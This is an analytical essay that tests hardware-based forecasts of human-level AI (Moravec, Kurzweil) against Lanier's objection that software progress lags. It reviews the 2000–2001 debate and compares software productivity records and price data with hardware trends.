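# Software engineering's productivity record as evidence against hardware-driven AI timelines

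## Forecasts of machine intelligence from hardware, and the objection from software

AI timelines are predictions of when machines will match human intelligence. Some forecasters base them on hardware. They estimate how much computation the human brain performs, work out when a computer of that power will become affordable, and take that year as the date. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University made these hardware-driven forecasts from the 1970s onward, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the method to a much larger audience in the 1990s.

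Critics of these forecasts replied that software improves far more slowly than hardware, and that large programs break in ways that small ones do not. If machine intelligence depends on software, the falling price of computation is weak evidence about when it will arrive. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave this objection its best-known form in 2000. By then software engineers had spent decades measuring their output and failures, so much of the argument can be checked.

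### Moore's law

The forecasts lean on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, was writing about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the chip and its package over more of them, but beyond a certain number, defects ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of the paper, Moore drew his line through only five points.

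Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Under the yearly doubling, components per chip should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which left roughly 100 for cleverer circuit and device design. Better design could add perhaps only another factor of four, so Moore lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years. In a later interview he credited the often-quoted figure of 18 months to Dave House of Intel, who reasoned that performance would double sooner than the component count because transistors were also getting faster. Moore also remarked that chip makers had come to plan by the curve, so that by then it drove progress as well as describing it.

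### From the retina to a date

To turn this trend into a date for machine intelligence, a forecaster needs a figure for the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took his from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

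1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimates that it performs the equivalent of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Supercomputers in 1998 could do a few million MIPS but cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would devote one to imitating a single person. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain takes between 26 and 27 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, a 12-month doubling time gives 2017, 18 months gives 2030, and two years gives 2043. Moravec concluded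 from a chart of 150 machines going back to 1900 that home computers would reach the brain's power before 2030.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is the least certain input, but errors in it change the forecast date surprisingly little. Sandberg (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a set of replies in the same journal, counted signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and reached 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Because computing power grows exponentially, a hundredfold error shifts the date by fewer than seven doublings, or about ten years at the 18-month rate. This tolerance for error accounts for much of the method's appeal.

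The choice of machine matters more. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reviewed his own earlier forecasts, which are shown here with Kurzweil's.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years on |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
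| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, about 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | A personal "neural computer" | 2012 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | A $4,000 device | 2019 |

Moravec's date slipped by more than forty years between 1974 and 1998, mostly because he changed his assumptions about funding, so the slippage is weak evidence that the forecast will always recede. The early date assumed a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, and in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) he still wrote of closing the gap in ten years. When no such programme came, he based his forecast on machines that an ordinary laboratory or household could buy. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold over the period. By the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed the 10^13 operations per second that he had thought sufficient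 in the 1980s, though no roboticist could use one.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but he offset the difference by assuming faster hardware growth. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he assumed that each doubling of Moore's law would double both the number of computing elements and their speed, so a machine built to imitate neurons would improve fourfold every 18 months and match the brain in 2012. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, moved the date to 2019 and put the price at $4,000. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, quotes this forecast and compares it with a high-end Apple desktop of the time, which cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second, about 1/1,800 of Kurzweil's brain figure. One desktop is a crude test, since other hardware may have offered cheaper computation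 that year, but a gap this large suggests that the hardware half of his forecast ran late, regardless of software.

Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to arrive about ten years after the hardware. In March 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor in *'Human' machines* that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain and re-create its processes in a computer. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted a $1,000 computer with the brain's processing power by around 2020 and the software of intelligence "largely mastered" by 2029. He expected the software to come from copying the brain, and he expected scanning to improve exponentially because it also relies on computation.

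### Why Moravec thought speed set the pace

Moravec's forecast also assumes that capable programs will follow once capable machines are cheap. He supported this assumption with the history of AI research. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. AI made little progress during this period. After 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and computers began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country.

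Moravec also had an account of where the software would come from, in which faster hardware changes how people make it. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best programs were finely hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, a program could evaluate so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable parameters, that a learning procedure set the parameters better than a programmer could. Character-reading software had already changed in this way. Versions from the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and their successors learned typefaces from examples.

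Moravec's main example was chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and a general-purpose computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That makes about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He took the near-even match as support for his retina estimate, arguing that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He offered no independent evidence for that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

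### The objection before 2000

Doubts about this assumption are as old as the forecasts. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He jokingly put the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that this might seem plausible for reasoning but could not be right for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone would overwhelm the machines. This is a good reply to McCarthy, but it shows that speed is necessary without showing that it is enough.

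The economist Robin Hanson pressed the second question in the 1998 commentary. Progress had followed hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, Hanson argued, there was no particular reason for progress on the problems they chose to follow the speed of machines. Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform and had produced little. The systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a high-end desktop would give it Deep Blue's power, which would leave human-level AI as "merely"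 a small matter of programming.

Moravec conceded that if a few researchers were given enormous computing power overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. In his model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become fast enough. If all but ten are sacked and the savings are spent on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but ten people cannot get through the necessary trial and error in time. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete until it included how many trials the job takes, the resources each one takes, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. The software objection applies to Moravec's own model because, if trial and error takes human labour, the date depends on how quickly people can turn ideas into working programs.

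Software engineers had an opinion about that. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system for its System/360 computers, had argued in 1986 that no single tool on the horizon would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, and by the late 1990s complaints that software was holding back the benefits of faster chips had reached the chip industry's own trade press. Joined to the doubts of Hanson and Duch, this gives the objection as follows:

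1. Human-level machine intelligence requires suitable software as well as sufficient computing speed.
2. Software improves much more slowly than hardware, and it becomes more brittle as it grows.
3. Faster hardware does not cure the slowness or the brittleness.
4. Therefore the software will arrive later than the affordable hardware, and dates that forecasters read off the price of computation are too early.

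Everyone in the debate agrees that software is necessary; Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient". The claim that software improves slowly and grows more brittle concerns the historical record, so measurements can settle much of it. The main disagreement is over whether faster hardware can solve these problems. Moravec thought it could, because a fast enough machine can learn what nobody has the patience to write.

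Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion. Slow improvement delays the software only if much work remains, and none of the premises establishes how much. Programmers can also work while the hardware is still getting cheaper, so what matters is how much work remains when the machine becomes affordable. The argument also depends on software for intelligence being enough like payroll systems and operating systems for their history to be a fair guide to its future. To answer Kurzweil in particular, the critic has to show that his ten-year allowance was too short.

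### Four meanings of software progress

Progress in "software" covers at least four quantities that can move in different directions, but both sides spoke of it as one.

Engineers usually use "software productivity" to mean the amount of working software produced per unit of human labour. To compare programs in different languages, researchers often measure size in function points, which count what a program does for its user rather than its lines of code. If people had to program machine intelligence by hand, this rate would largely determine when it arrived. The rate matters less if a program acquires most of its content from examples.

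The speed of software on a given machine is separate from programmers' productivity, and it directly affects a hardware-driven forecast. An algorithmic speed-up produces the same answer with less computation. Newer programs can also waste the added capacity of newer machines, as in the saying known as Wirth's law, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. If an edge could be detected in 10 instructions where Moravec allowed 100, and the rest of the brain's work shrank in proportion, his estimate of the computing power required would fall tenfold. With hardware doubling every 18 months, the forecast date would move about five years earlier.

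Reliability concerns how often programs fail and how badly. A brittle program fails completely when something changes slightly, while a program that degrades gracefully loses performance gradually as damage or noise increases. Programmers could become more productive every year and still write brittle programs. A machine with general intelligence would constantly meet situations its makers had not planned for, so brittleness would be a bigger problem for it than for a payroll system.

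The last measure is what programs can do, and chess shows that it can diverge widely from the others. The best programs went from a beginner's rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. No one supposes that chess programmers became millions of times more productive. Chess programs depend mostly on search, so faster hardware was nearly enough to improve them, although critics had said that hardware could not make up for slow progress in software. Hanson would reply that chess is a special case, which was a reasonable view in 1998.

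Moravec and Kurzweil forecast what programs would be able to do, while the evidence software engineers had gathered by 2000 mostly concerned output per programmer and reliability. A critic who uses that evidence to argue that machine intelligence will arrive late has to assume that capability cannot get far ahead of productivity or reliability. That assumption looked much safer in 2000 than it does given the trained neural networks of 2026.

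## Lanier, Kurzweil and the debate of 2000 and 2001

Lanier published his software objection, *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000), in the autumn of 2000 on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists commented on one another's essays. He attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". Several are philosophical, such as the belief that people are no more than patterns of information. He argued against hardware-driven forecasts under the fifth, that Moore's law will accelerate qualitative as well as quantitative changes in information systems. The sixth is that computers will suddenly overtake humanity, perhaps around 2020, which he associated with Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

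Lanier accepted the hardware trend. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he argued that before computers could design their own successors, someone would have to write the software to start the process, and he saw no evidence that people could. He had tried something similar himself. He told MetroActive in a 2001 profile that he had spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software that wasn't brittle.

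### Why software "breaks before it bends"

Lanier described software as brittle, saying it "breaks before it bends". His 2006 essay *The Gory Antigora*, published in Cato Unbound, explains the idea more fully by comparing programs with DNA. A small change in DNA usually alters the organism slightly or not at all, so evolution can work by small steps. A small change in a program too often crashes it, and the programmer can't tell from the crash whether the change was in the right direction.

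Lanier's example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them by content. Around 1990 the job took about an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster and larger laptop, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

One is that the time many algorithms take grows faster than the amount of data. If it grows with the square of the data, a hundred times as much data means 10,000 times as much work, and a machine a hundred times faster still needs a hundred times as long. But this probably explains little of the indexing example. Building an index is largely sorting, and the work in a good sort grows as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of items. Going from a million items to a hundred million multiplies the work by about 133, so an hour's job would take about 80 minutes on a machine a hundred times faster.

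Lanier's next reason, that different parts of a computer improve at different rates, fits better. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections to them. If the disk held a hundred times as much and the connection was ten times faster, reading the whole disk would take ten times as long however fast the processor was, so a job that once took an hour would take all night. If this is roughly what happened, the example is poor evidence that software had got worse, because the cause was a hardware bottleneck and the new laptop was indexing many more files. It does count against forecasters who look only at instructions per second.

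His remaining reasons concern programmers. As a program grows, more of it consists of legacy code, old code kept because other software depends on it. Code from different periods is incompatible in subtle ways, and someone has to find and fix each conflict. Planning ahead would help later programmers but takes time, and faster chips push companies to release new versions sooner. By this argument, Moore's law makes software worse. Lanier gave no measurements to support it, but he described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs grow to use up each gain in speed, a complaint the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth had already made.

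Lanier also admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. This concession is larger than he suggested, because Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting abilities of this kind. His conclusion was conditional too, as he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the problems with software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

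### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier thought the most important question was whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. If it is, machines that write their own code will face it too, and a burst of self-improvement becomes much less likely.

Lanier did not claim to know the answer, but he found "metaphorical support" for the intrinsic view in biology, where evolution is slow overall even though germs develop resistance to drugs quickly. He suggested that living things and software both consist of layers, with slow-changing ones protecting a space in which others can change fast, as an operating system does for its applications. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs adapt quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can quickly write a Java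 applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it will look much like every other applet.

Lanier aimed this point at colleagues who hoped that a neural network running on Linux might grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. A few analogies cannot establish a general law, and trained networks now look like a counterexample. Most large ones run on Linux. Retraining them with more data and computation has greatly changed what they can do, while the operating system has changed little. Lanier's claim about the slow layers is better supported, since the networks still depend on them.

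Lanier later sounded less sure that software's problems were intrinsic. In an Edge talk quoted in FoAM's *Gordian Software*, he compared software with medicine, the other field where people expect expensive efforts to fail. Software seemed to him less forgivable, because people make it and ought to be able to engineer it to be less confusing.

### Holland and the game of Go

John Holland had raised a related objection in April 2000, at a Stanford symposium on Kurzweil's prediction of "spiritual machines". Holland invented genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, so he was doubting the power of his own method. According to *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an audience member's account on Slashdot, he said that progress in software had not followed Moore's law. He expected machine intelligence eventually, but not by 2100, the date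 under discussion. A programmer who wants to evolve an intelligent program needs a fitness function, the score that decides which candidates survive, and an environment to train them in. Faster machines supply neither, and Holland said it was often unclear what either should be.

He used the board game Go to illustrate the limits of computer speed. According to the attendee, he said Go has about 10^30 times as many positions as chess, which if anything understates the gap. Adding rows and columns makes the number grow exponentially. If a program had to examine every position, overcoming a factor of 10^30 would take about 100 doublings of computer speed, or a century at one doubling a year.

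Programs needed much less time than that. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It examined a tiny fraction of the possible positions, using neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. Its designers had trained the networks on human games and on games the program played against itself. Holland was right that the deep search that worked for chess would not be enough for Go. But the number of positions was a poor measure of the difficulty, since chess also has far too many to examine and Deep Blue had won anyway. Go programs had lacked a good way to judge a position, and AlphaGo's designers got one by training, which used a great deal of computation. That supports Moravec's view that fast machines let learning take over from writing programs by hand.

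Holland's worry about fitness functions still applies after AlphaGo. AlphaGo's designers had an exact score to train against because the rules of Go determine who has won, but nobody has such a score for general intelligence.

Holland also told the audience that 30-year predictions had always been wrong unless a strong theory lay behind them. This objection applies to Lanier as well as Kurzweil. Lanier argued that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the next half century of software resembled the last, and he had no strong theory of software either.

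### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Lanier in July 2001, in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He diagnosed "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underrate exponential progress. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. The comparison supports his case only if software is also improving exponentially and fast enough, so his argument depends heavily on his evidence about software.

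Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle. He said that programs were landing a growing share of aircraft and monitoring patients in critical care, and that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. These examples refute the idea that large programs must fail often, but Lanier had made a narrower claim, that nobody can make complex software both reliable and modifiable except approximately and at great expense. Kurzweil did not mention what the landing software cost or what it would cost to change.

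Lanier had complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had 15 years earlier. Kurzweil argued that faster chips would have removed the delay if users had not kept asking for more functions. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a 15-year-old machine. The same reply also answers the indexing example.

Kurzweil's best evidence was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and handled continuous speech after five minutes of training. Vocabulary per dollar rose 10,000-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 14 months. Part of the fall in price may reflect a bigger market, since an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, but that does not explain the larger vocabulary. This was one product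 category, and Kurzweil, who worked in pattern recognition, chose it. Still, the programs' capabilities improved almost as fast as hardware.

Kurzweil estimated from 40 years of writing software that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He said that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. That is a gain of roughly tenfold or somewhat more, which implies a doubling time of six to eight years. This comparison is one manager's recollection of his own projects, which is much weaker evidence than measurements across many firms.

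The two rates diverge enormously over the period his forecast covers. The table includes the slower hardware rate that Lanier used.

| | Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' productivity (Kurzweil) | 6 years | 3 times | 32 times |
| Hardware (Lanier) | 18 months | 100 times | 1 million times |
| Hardware (Kurzweil) | 1 year | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

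If people have to write machine intelligence by hand, these figures support Lanier's position. In the ten years Kurzweil allowed for the software to catch up with the hardware, programmers would become only about three times as productive, so the extra decade would help little unless the software was nearly finished when the hardware arrived. Still, a 32-fold gain is substantial, since a workforce of constant size would produce in 30 years what would have taken it about 270 years at its 2001 pace. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the job, which Lanier did not estimate.

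Kurzweil argued that writing the software for a mind is a smaller job than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 23 million once the repetition is removed, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word. He estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome contains, so the genome must specify a process that starts from partly random wiring and organises itself through experience. This is a serious objection to the assumption that programmers must put in every detail of a mind by hand. It is weaker evidence about how long they would need to find the right process, because a short program can be very hard to discover, and evolution took billions of years to produce the genome.

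Kurzweil's answer on brittleness relied on the same idea. Engineers in his field used "self-organizing" methods, which adjust themselves to data. His examples were neural networks, genetic algorithms and Markov models (which represent a process by the probabilities of moving between states). He claimed that these methods could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic, though he warned that they were no easy short cut. He gave no failure rates, and researchers have since tested the claim on trained networks.

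If Kurzweil was right, the figures support his position over Lanier's, because the billion-fold growth in hardware matters far more than the 32-fold growth in productivity.

Kurzweil cited Lloyd Watts's models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound as evidence that engineers could copy the brain's methods. Watts's software, used as the front end of a speech recogniser, could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years. He also cited the brain in his reply to Lanier on worse-than-linear algorithms. The brain's connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet it sees and hears in real time, so efficient methods must exist. That is a good argument that the mathematics does not rule out machine intelligence, but it does not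 establish when machine intelligence will arrive. The trained networks of the 2020s owe little to brain scanning.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier also suggested that Kurzweil might be choosing points to fit his curves. He said a pessimist could do the same for space exploration by starting with Sputnik and Apollo and ending with the then-recent failures on Mars. Kurzweil replied that his trends became clearer as he added points, and asked whether any calculating device from 1901 could match the price-performance of one from 2001. Lanier had already agreed that computers were getting bigger and faster, but he doubted that computer science was improving at the same pace, and hardware graphs cannot settle that question.

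### Other replies

The historian of technology George Dyson agreed with Lanier that most code is bad, but was cheerful about it. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes Dyson's reply on Edge. In the early days of computing, programmers could debug their code but could not rely on the hardware, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Dyson held that running bad code on good hardware is an equivalent problem. He thought the mess of old subroutines and crashing operating systems was pushing software towards the fault tolerance of molecular biology, where molecules find one another by matching patterns and need no exact address.

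The analogy has a weak point. Von Neumann relied on many copies of a component and something like a majority vote, which works when the copies fail at random, but copies of a program contain the same bug and fail together.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticized Lanier's philosophy. He called Lanier a "closet Searlean", a phrase Kurzweil repeated, after John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Lanier had asked readers to judge his point about real and ideal computers separately from his other positions, and the software argument does not depend on Searle's.

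Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, shared some of Lanier's doubts but drew a more modest conclusion. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) he argued that faster chips need not become smarter. Kurzweil countered that he had recently talked with a German speaker through a program that translated both sides of the conversation. Dertouzos's laboratory had systems that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only on restricted subjects such as the weather or airline bookings. He did not count that as intelligence, which for him meant reasoning with common sense. He thought nobody had a basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not arrive. This position is easier to defend than a prediction of long delay, and it counts just as much against forecasts that give a date.

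### Lanier on trained networks

In his 2006 essay, Lanier called the core nature of software the "wild card" in his own scenarios. Removing its brittleness would make possible the rapid changes he had mocked. He warned readers against computer scientists who claimed to have done this already, because work on the problem produces many promising partial results that turn out to be useless.

Lanier now works on trained networks himself. Brown University (2026) describes him as Microsoft Research's "prime unifying scientist", and in *Oy, A.I* (2023) he mentions the bots he works on. He maintains that there is no AI, only a new kind of social collaboration in which programs combine what people have written. Goforth, in *Think of AI as a tool*, quotes him describing OpenAI's GPT-4 as something like a larger Wikipedia "mashed together using statistics".

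Lanier has since softened his view on brittleness. In a New Yorker essay of April 2023, which reallyducksoup's *there is no ai* (2023) reposted, he wrote that many of the uses of AI he likes depend on computers becoming less rigid, whereas digital things had until then been brittle. In 2000 he had complained that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics", so it makes sense that a statistical method would relieve the problem. His argument that AI is really collaboration concerns how people should understand these systems and who deserves credit for them, so it does not support the claim that software will hold them back. He still thinks people overlook the systems' faults. According to NAB Amplify, he argued in a 2024 essay that people learn nothing about the technology's weaknesses from words such as "intelligence" and "training".

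## How fast software productivity has grown

Kurzweil estimated from memory that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. Consultants and researchers have kept records of finished software projects since the late 1970s. Most show much slower growth, and some show none. The records differ, largely because nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure programmers' output.

### Measuring a programmer's output

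The oldest measure of output is lines of code. Lines are easy to count, but a line in one programming language can do the work of several in another. Suppose a job takes 10,000 lines in an old language and 4,000 in a newer one. In both languages, design and testing take 1,000 hours and programmers write ten lines an hour. The job then takes 2,000 hours in the old language, or 5 lines an hour overall, and 1,400 hours in the newer one, or 2.9 lines an hour. Measured in lines per hour, the team using the newer language looks 43% less productive, even though it finished the same job in 30% less time.

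Real figures can be just as erratic. QSM, a firm that sells software cost estimates, reports in *Familiar Metric Management* that the analyst Howard Rubin found a 59% fall in lines of code per professional between 1994 and 1996. QSM saw a comparable decline in its own records. The drop is too large and too fast to be explained by programmers losing ability.

Function points don't depend on the programming language. A trained counter lists the inputs, outputs, enquiries and stored files that a program offers its users, weights each one by its complexity and adds up the total. But the count barely reflects how well the program does its job, which is a serious gap for an argument about machine intelligence. A chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats the world champion would score about the same, because both take in a move and return one.

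Economists instead estimate productivity from prices. If programmers' wages rise by 4% a year and the price of the same program stays flat, programmers are probably producing about 4% more each year. This works for a word processor, which many people buy in successive versions, but not for a payroll system that one company commissions once, because there is no second sale to compare.

### What the project records show

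The most careful long-run study comes from Finland. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, by Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, examined 602 projects from 1978 to 2003 at 32 companies. The organisation that ran the database had re-counted the sizes of the older projects under rules similar to those used for the newer ones. Projects from 1978 to 1994 averaged 0.177 function points per hour, and those from 1997 to 2003 averaged 0.233, about a third more.

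The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, which implies productivity growth of 2% a year and a doubling time of about 35 years. But the database has few projects from before the late 1980s, so the typical gap may be closer to ten years. In that case productivity grew by almost 3% a year and would double in about 25 years.

Productivity varied widely around these averages. In banking it roughly doubled, from 0.116 to 0.237 function points per hour, while in manufacturing it stayed at about 0.34. When Premraj and colleagues allowed for business sector and type of project, productivity improved until the early 1990s, slipped until about 1997, then recovered gradually and levelled out. The company that ran a project accounted for 26% of the variation in productivity, and the year for only 8%.

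*Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* (Reifer, 2017) found a similar rate for American firms. Reifer compared databases from 2000 and 2010, the second covering 1,000 projects at 93 organisations. Output per staff-month rose by 31.8% on commercial projects and by 17.1% on defence projects, which gives doubling times of 25 and 44 years. The firms supplied their records in confidence, so outsiders cannot check his figures.

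The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) collects project records from organisations around the world. Its *Global IT Industry Productivity Is Worse Now Than It Was 20 Years* (2011) reported that productivity fell 66% between 1989 and 2009, based on close to 6,000 projects. At that rate productivity halves every 13 years. Capers Jones, a prominent specialist in software measurement, called the underlying report "an excellent study". Part of the fall may reflect better quality, since the share of projects with formal quality assurance rose from almost none to nearly 80%. *The Variation of Software Development Productivity 1995-2005* (Jiang, Naudé and Comstock, 2007) analysed 4,106 projects from the same repository and found that productivity moved irregularly, with no consistent improvement. Organisations choose which projects to submit, so the mix can change from year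 to year, and this probably explains much of a fall as large as 66%.

QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* covers more than 10,000 business projects since 1980. QSM scores each project on an index that combines size, effort and time to completion. The average score peaked in the 1990s and has been essentially flat since 2000. QSM suspects the peak was partly artificial, because large projects to repair the Y2K date fault involved little original design.

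A cruder measure, dividing average code size by average hours in QSM's table of averages by decade, gives 4.2 lines an hour in the 1980s, 4.6 in the 1990s, 4.5 in the 2000s and 2.8 after 2010. Java replaced COBOL as the most common language after 2000, so the fall may be partly because newer languages need fewer lines for the same task.

| Source | Years | Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
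| Premraj and colleagues | 1978–2003 | Function points per hour | Up about a third | 25 to 35 years |
| Reifer, commercial | 2000–2010 | Adjusted lines per staff-month | Up 31.8% | 25 years |
| Reifer, defence | 2000–2010 | Adjusted lines per staff-month | Up 17.1% | 44 years |
| QSM | 2000 onwards | Index of size, effort and time | Flat | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1995–2005 | ISBSG project records | Irregular | None |
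| ISBSG | 1989–2009 | ISBSG project records | Down 66% | Halves in 13 years |

Hardware improved far faster over the same years. On the quality-adjusted figures in Byrne and Corrado's *ICT Asset Prices* (2017), the price of computers and peripherals halved about every three years during each of the periods that the Finnish, ISBSG and Reifer data cover. That is slower than the 12 to 18 months that Kurzweil and Lanier assumed, partly because the figure includes printers and other equipment that improved slowly. It is still about eight times faster than the shortest doubling time in the table.

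### Project size and reused code

Many models of software cost assume that large programs take more work per unit of size. They use the formula

effort = *a* × size^*b*

where *a* and *b* are constants that the modeller fits to past projects. If *b* is greater than 1, productivity falls as programs grow. The software economist Barry Boehm put *b* at 1.20 for programs embedded in larger machinery. At that value, a program ten times as large takes about 16 times the work. This would be bad news for anyone hoping to write a mind by hand.

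The project records do not confirm that larger projects are less productive. Premraj and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.01, so effort grew roughly in line with size. In QSM's data, larger projects were more productive on every measure the firm used. But the databases include only completed projects. A cancelled large project uses up years of labour that the average leaves out, so completed large projects look more productive than large projects in general.

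The average project in QSM's records delivered 67% less new and modified code in the 2010s than in the early 1980s, and function points per project fell by 59%. Small projects score lower in these records, so a flat average could hide some improvement among projects of the same size.

Reused code probably hides more of the growth. Programmers now assemble much of a new product from libraries, frameworks and open-source components. QSM counts only the code that a team writes or modifies, while Reifer counts a reused line as 0.15 of a new one and a line carried over from an earlier version as 0.02. If a team writes 10,000 lines and reuses 90,000 from components designed for reuse, it has produced 10,000 lines by QSM's rule and 23,500 by Reifer's, though its customer receives 100,000. If the share of reused code rises over the years, QSM's rule will miss most of the gain. This is hard to correct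 for because, as QSM acknowledges, fewer projects now report how much code they reuse. Function points handle reuse better in principle, because they measure the functions that users get, whoever wrote the code.

Smaller choices about what to count also affect measured productivity. According to Reifer, counting comments and blank lines adds 20% to 40% to a program's size, and leaving out the early stages of a project raises measured productivity by 40% to 60%. Either could match or exceed the gain he found over a decade. *Understanding Software Productivity*, a survey of earlier measurement studies, concluded that, depending on the measure, a modest change in technology could appear to raise productivity by 300% in five years and a major change could appear to achieve little.

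### Packaged and custom software prices

Prices seem to avoid these problems, and they give a much more optimistic figure for some software. Byrne and Corrado separated packaged software, which a company sells in standard form to many buyers, from custom software and programs that firms write for themselves. The table shows annual price changes, with the time each price took to halve in brackets.

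| | 1963–1987 | 1987–2004 | 2004–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | −17.1% (3.7 years) | −21.2% (2.9 years) | −17.0% (3.7 years) |
| Packaged software | −9.8% (6.7 years) | −9.0% (7.3 years) | −7.0% (9.6 years) |
| Custom and in-house software | 0.0% (never) | −2.0% (34 years) | −2.2% (31 years) |

Between 1987 and 2015, a dollar came to buy roughly 450 times as much computer equipment, 11 times as much packaged software and 1.8 times as much custom software. Up to 2004, the growth for packaged software was close to Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years.

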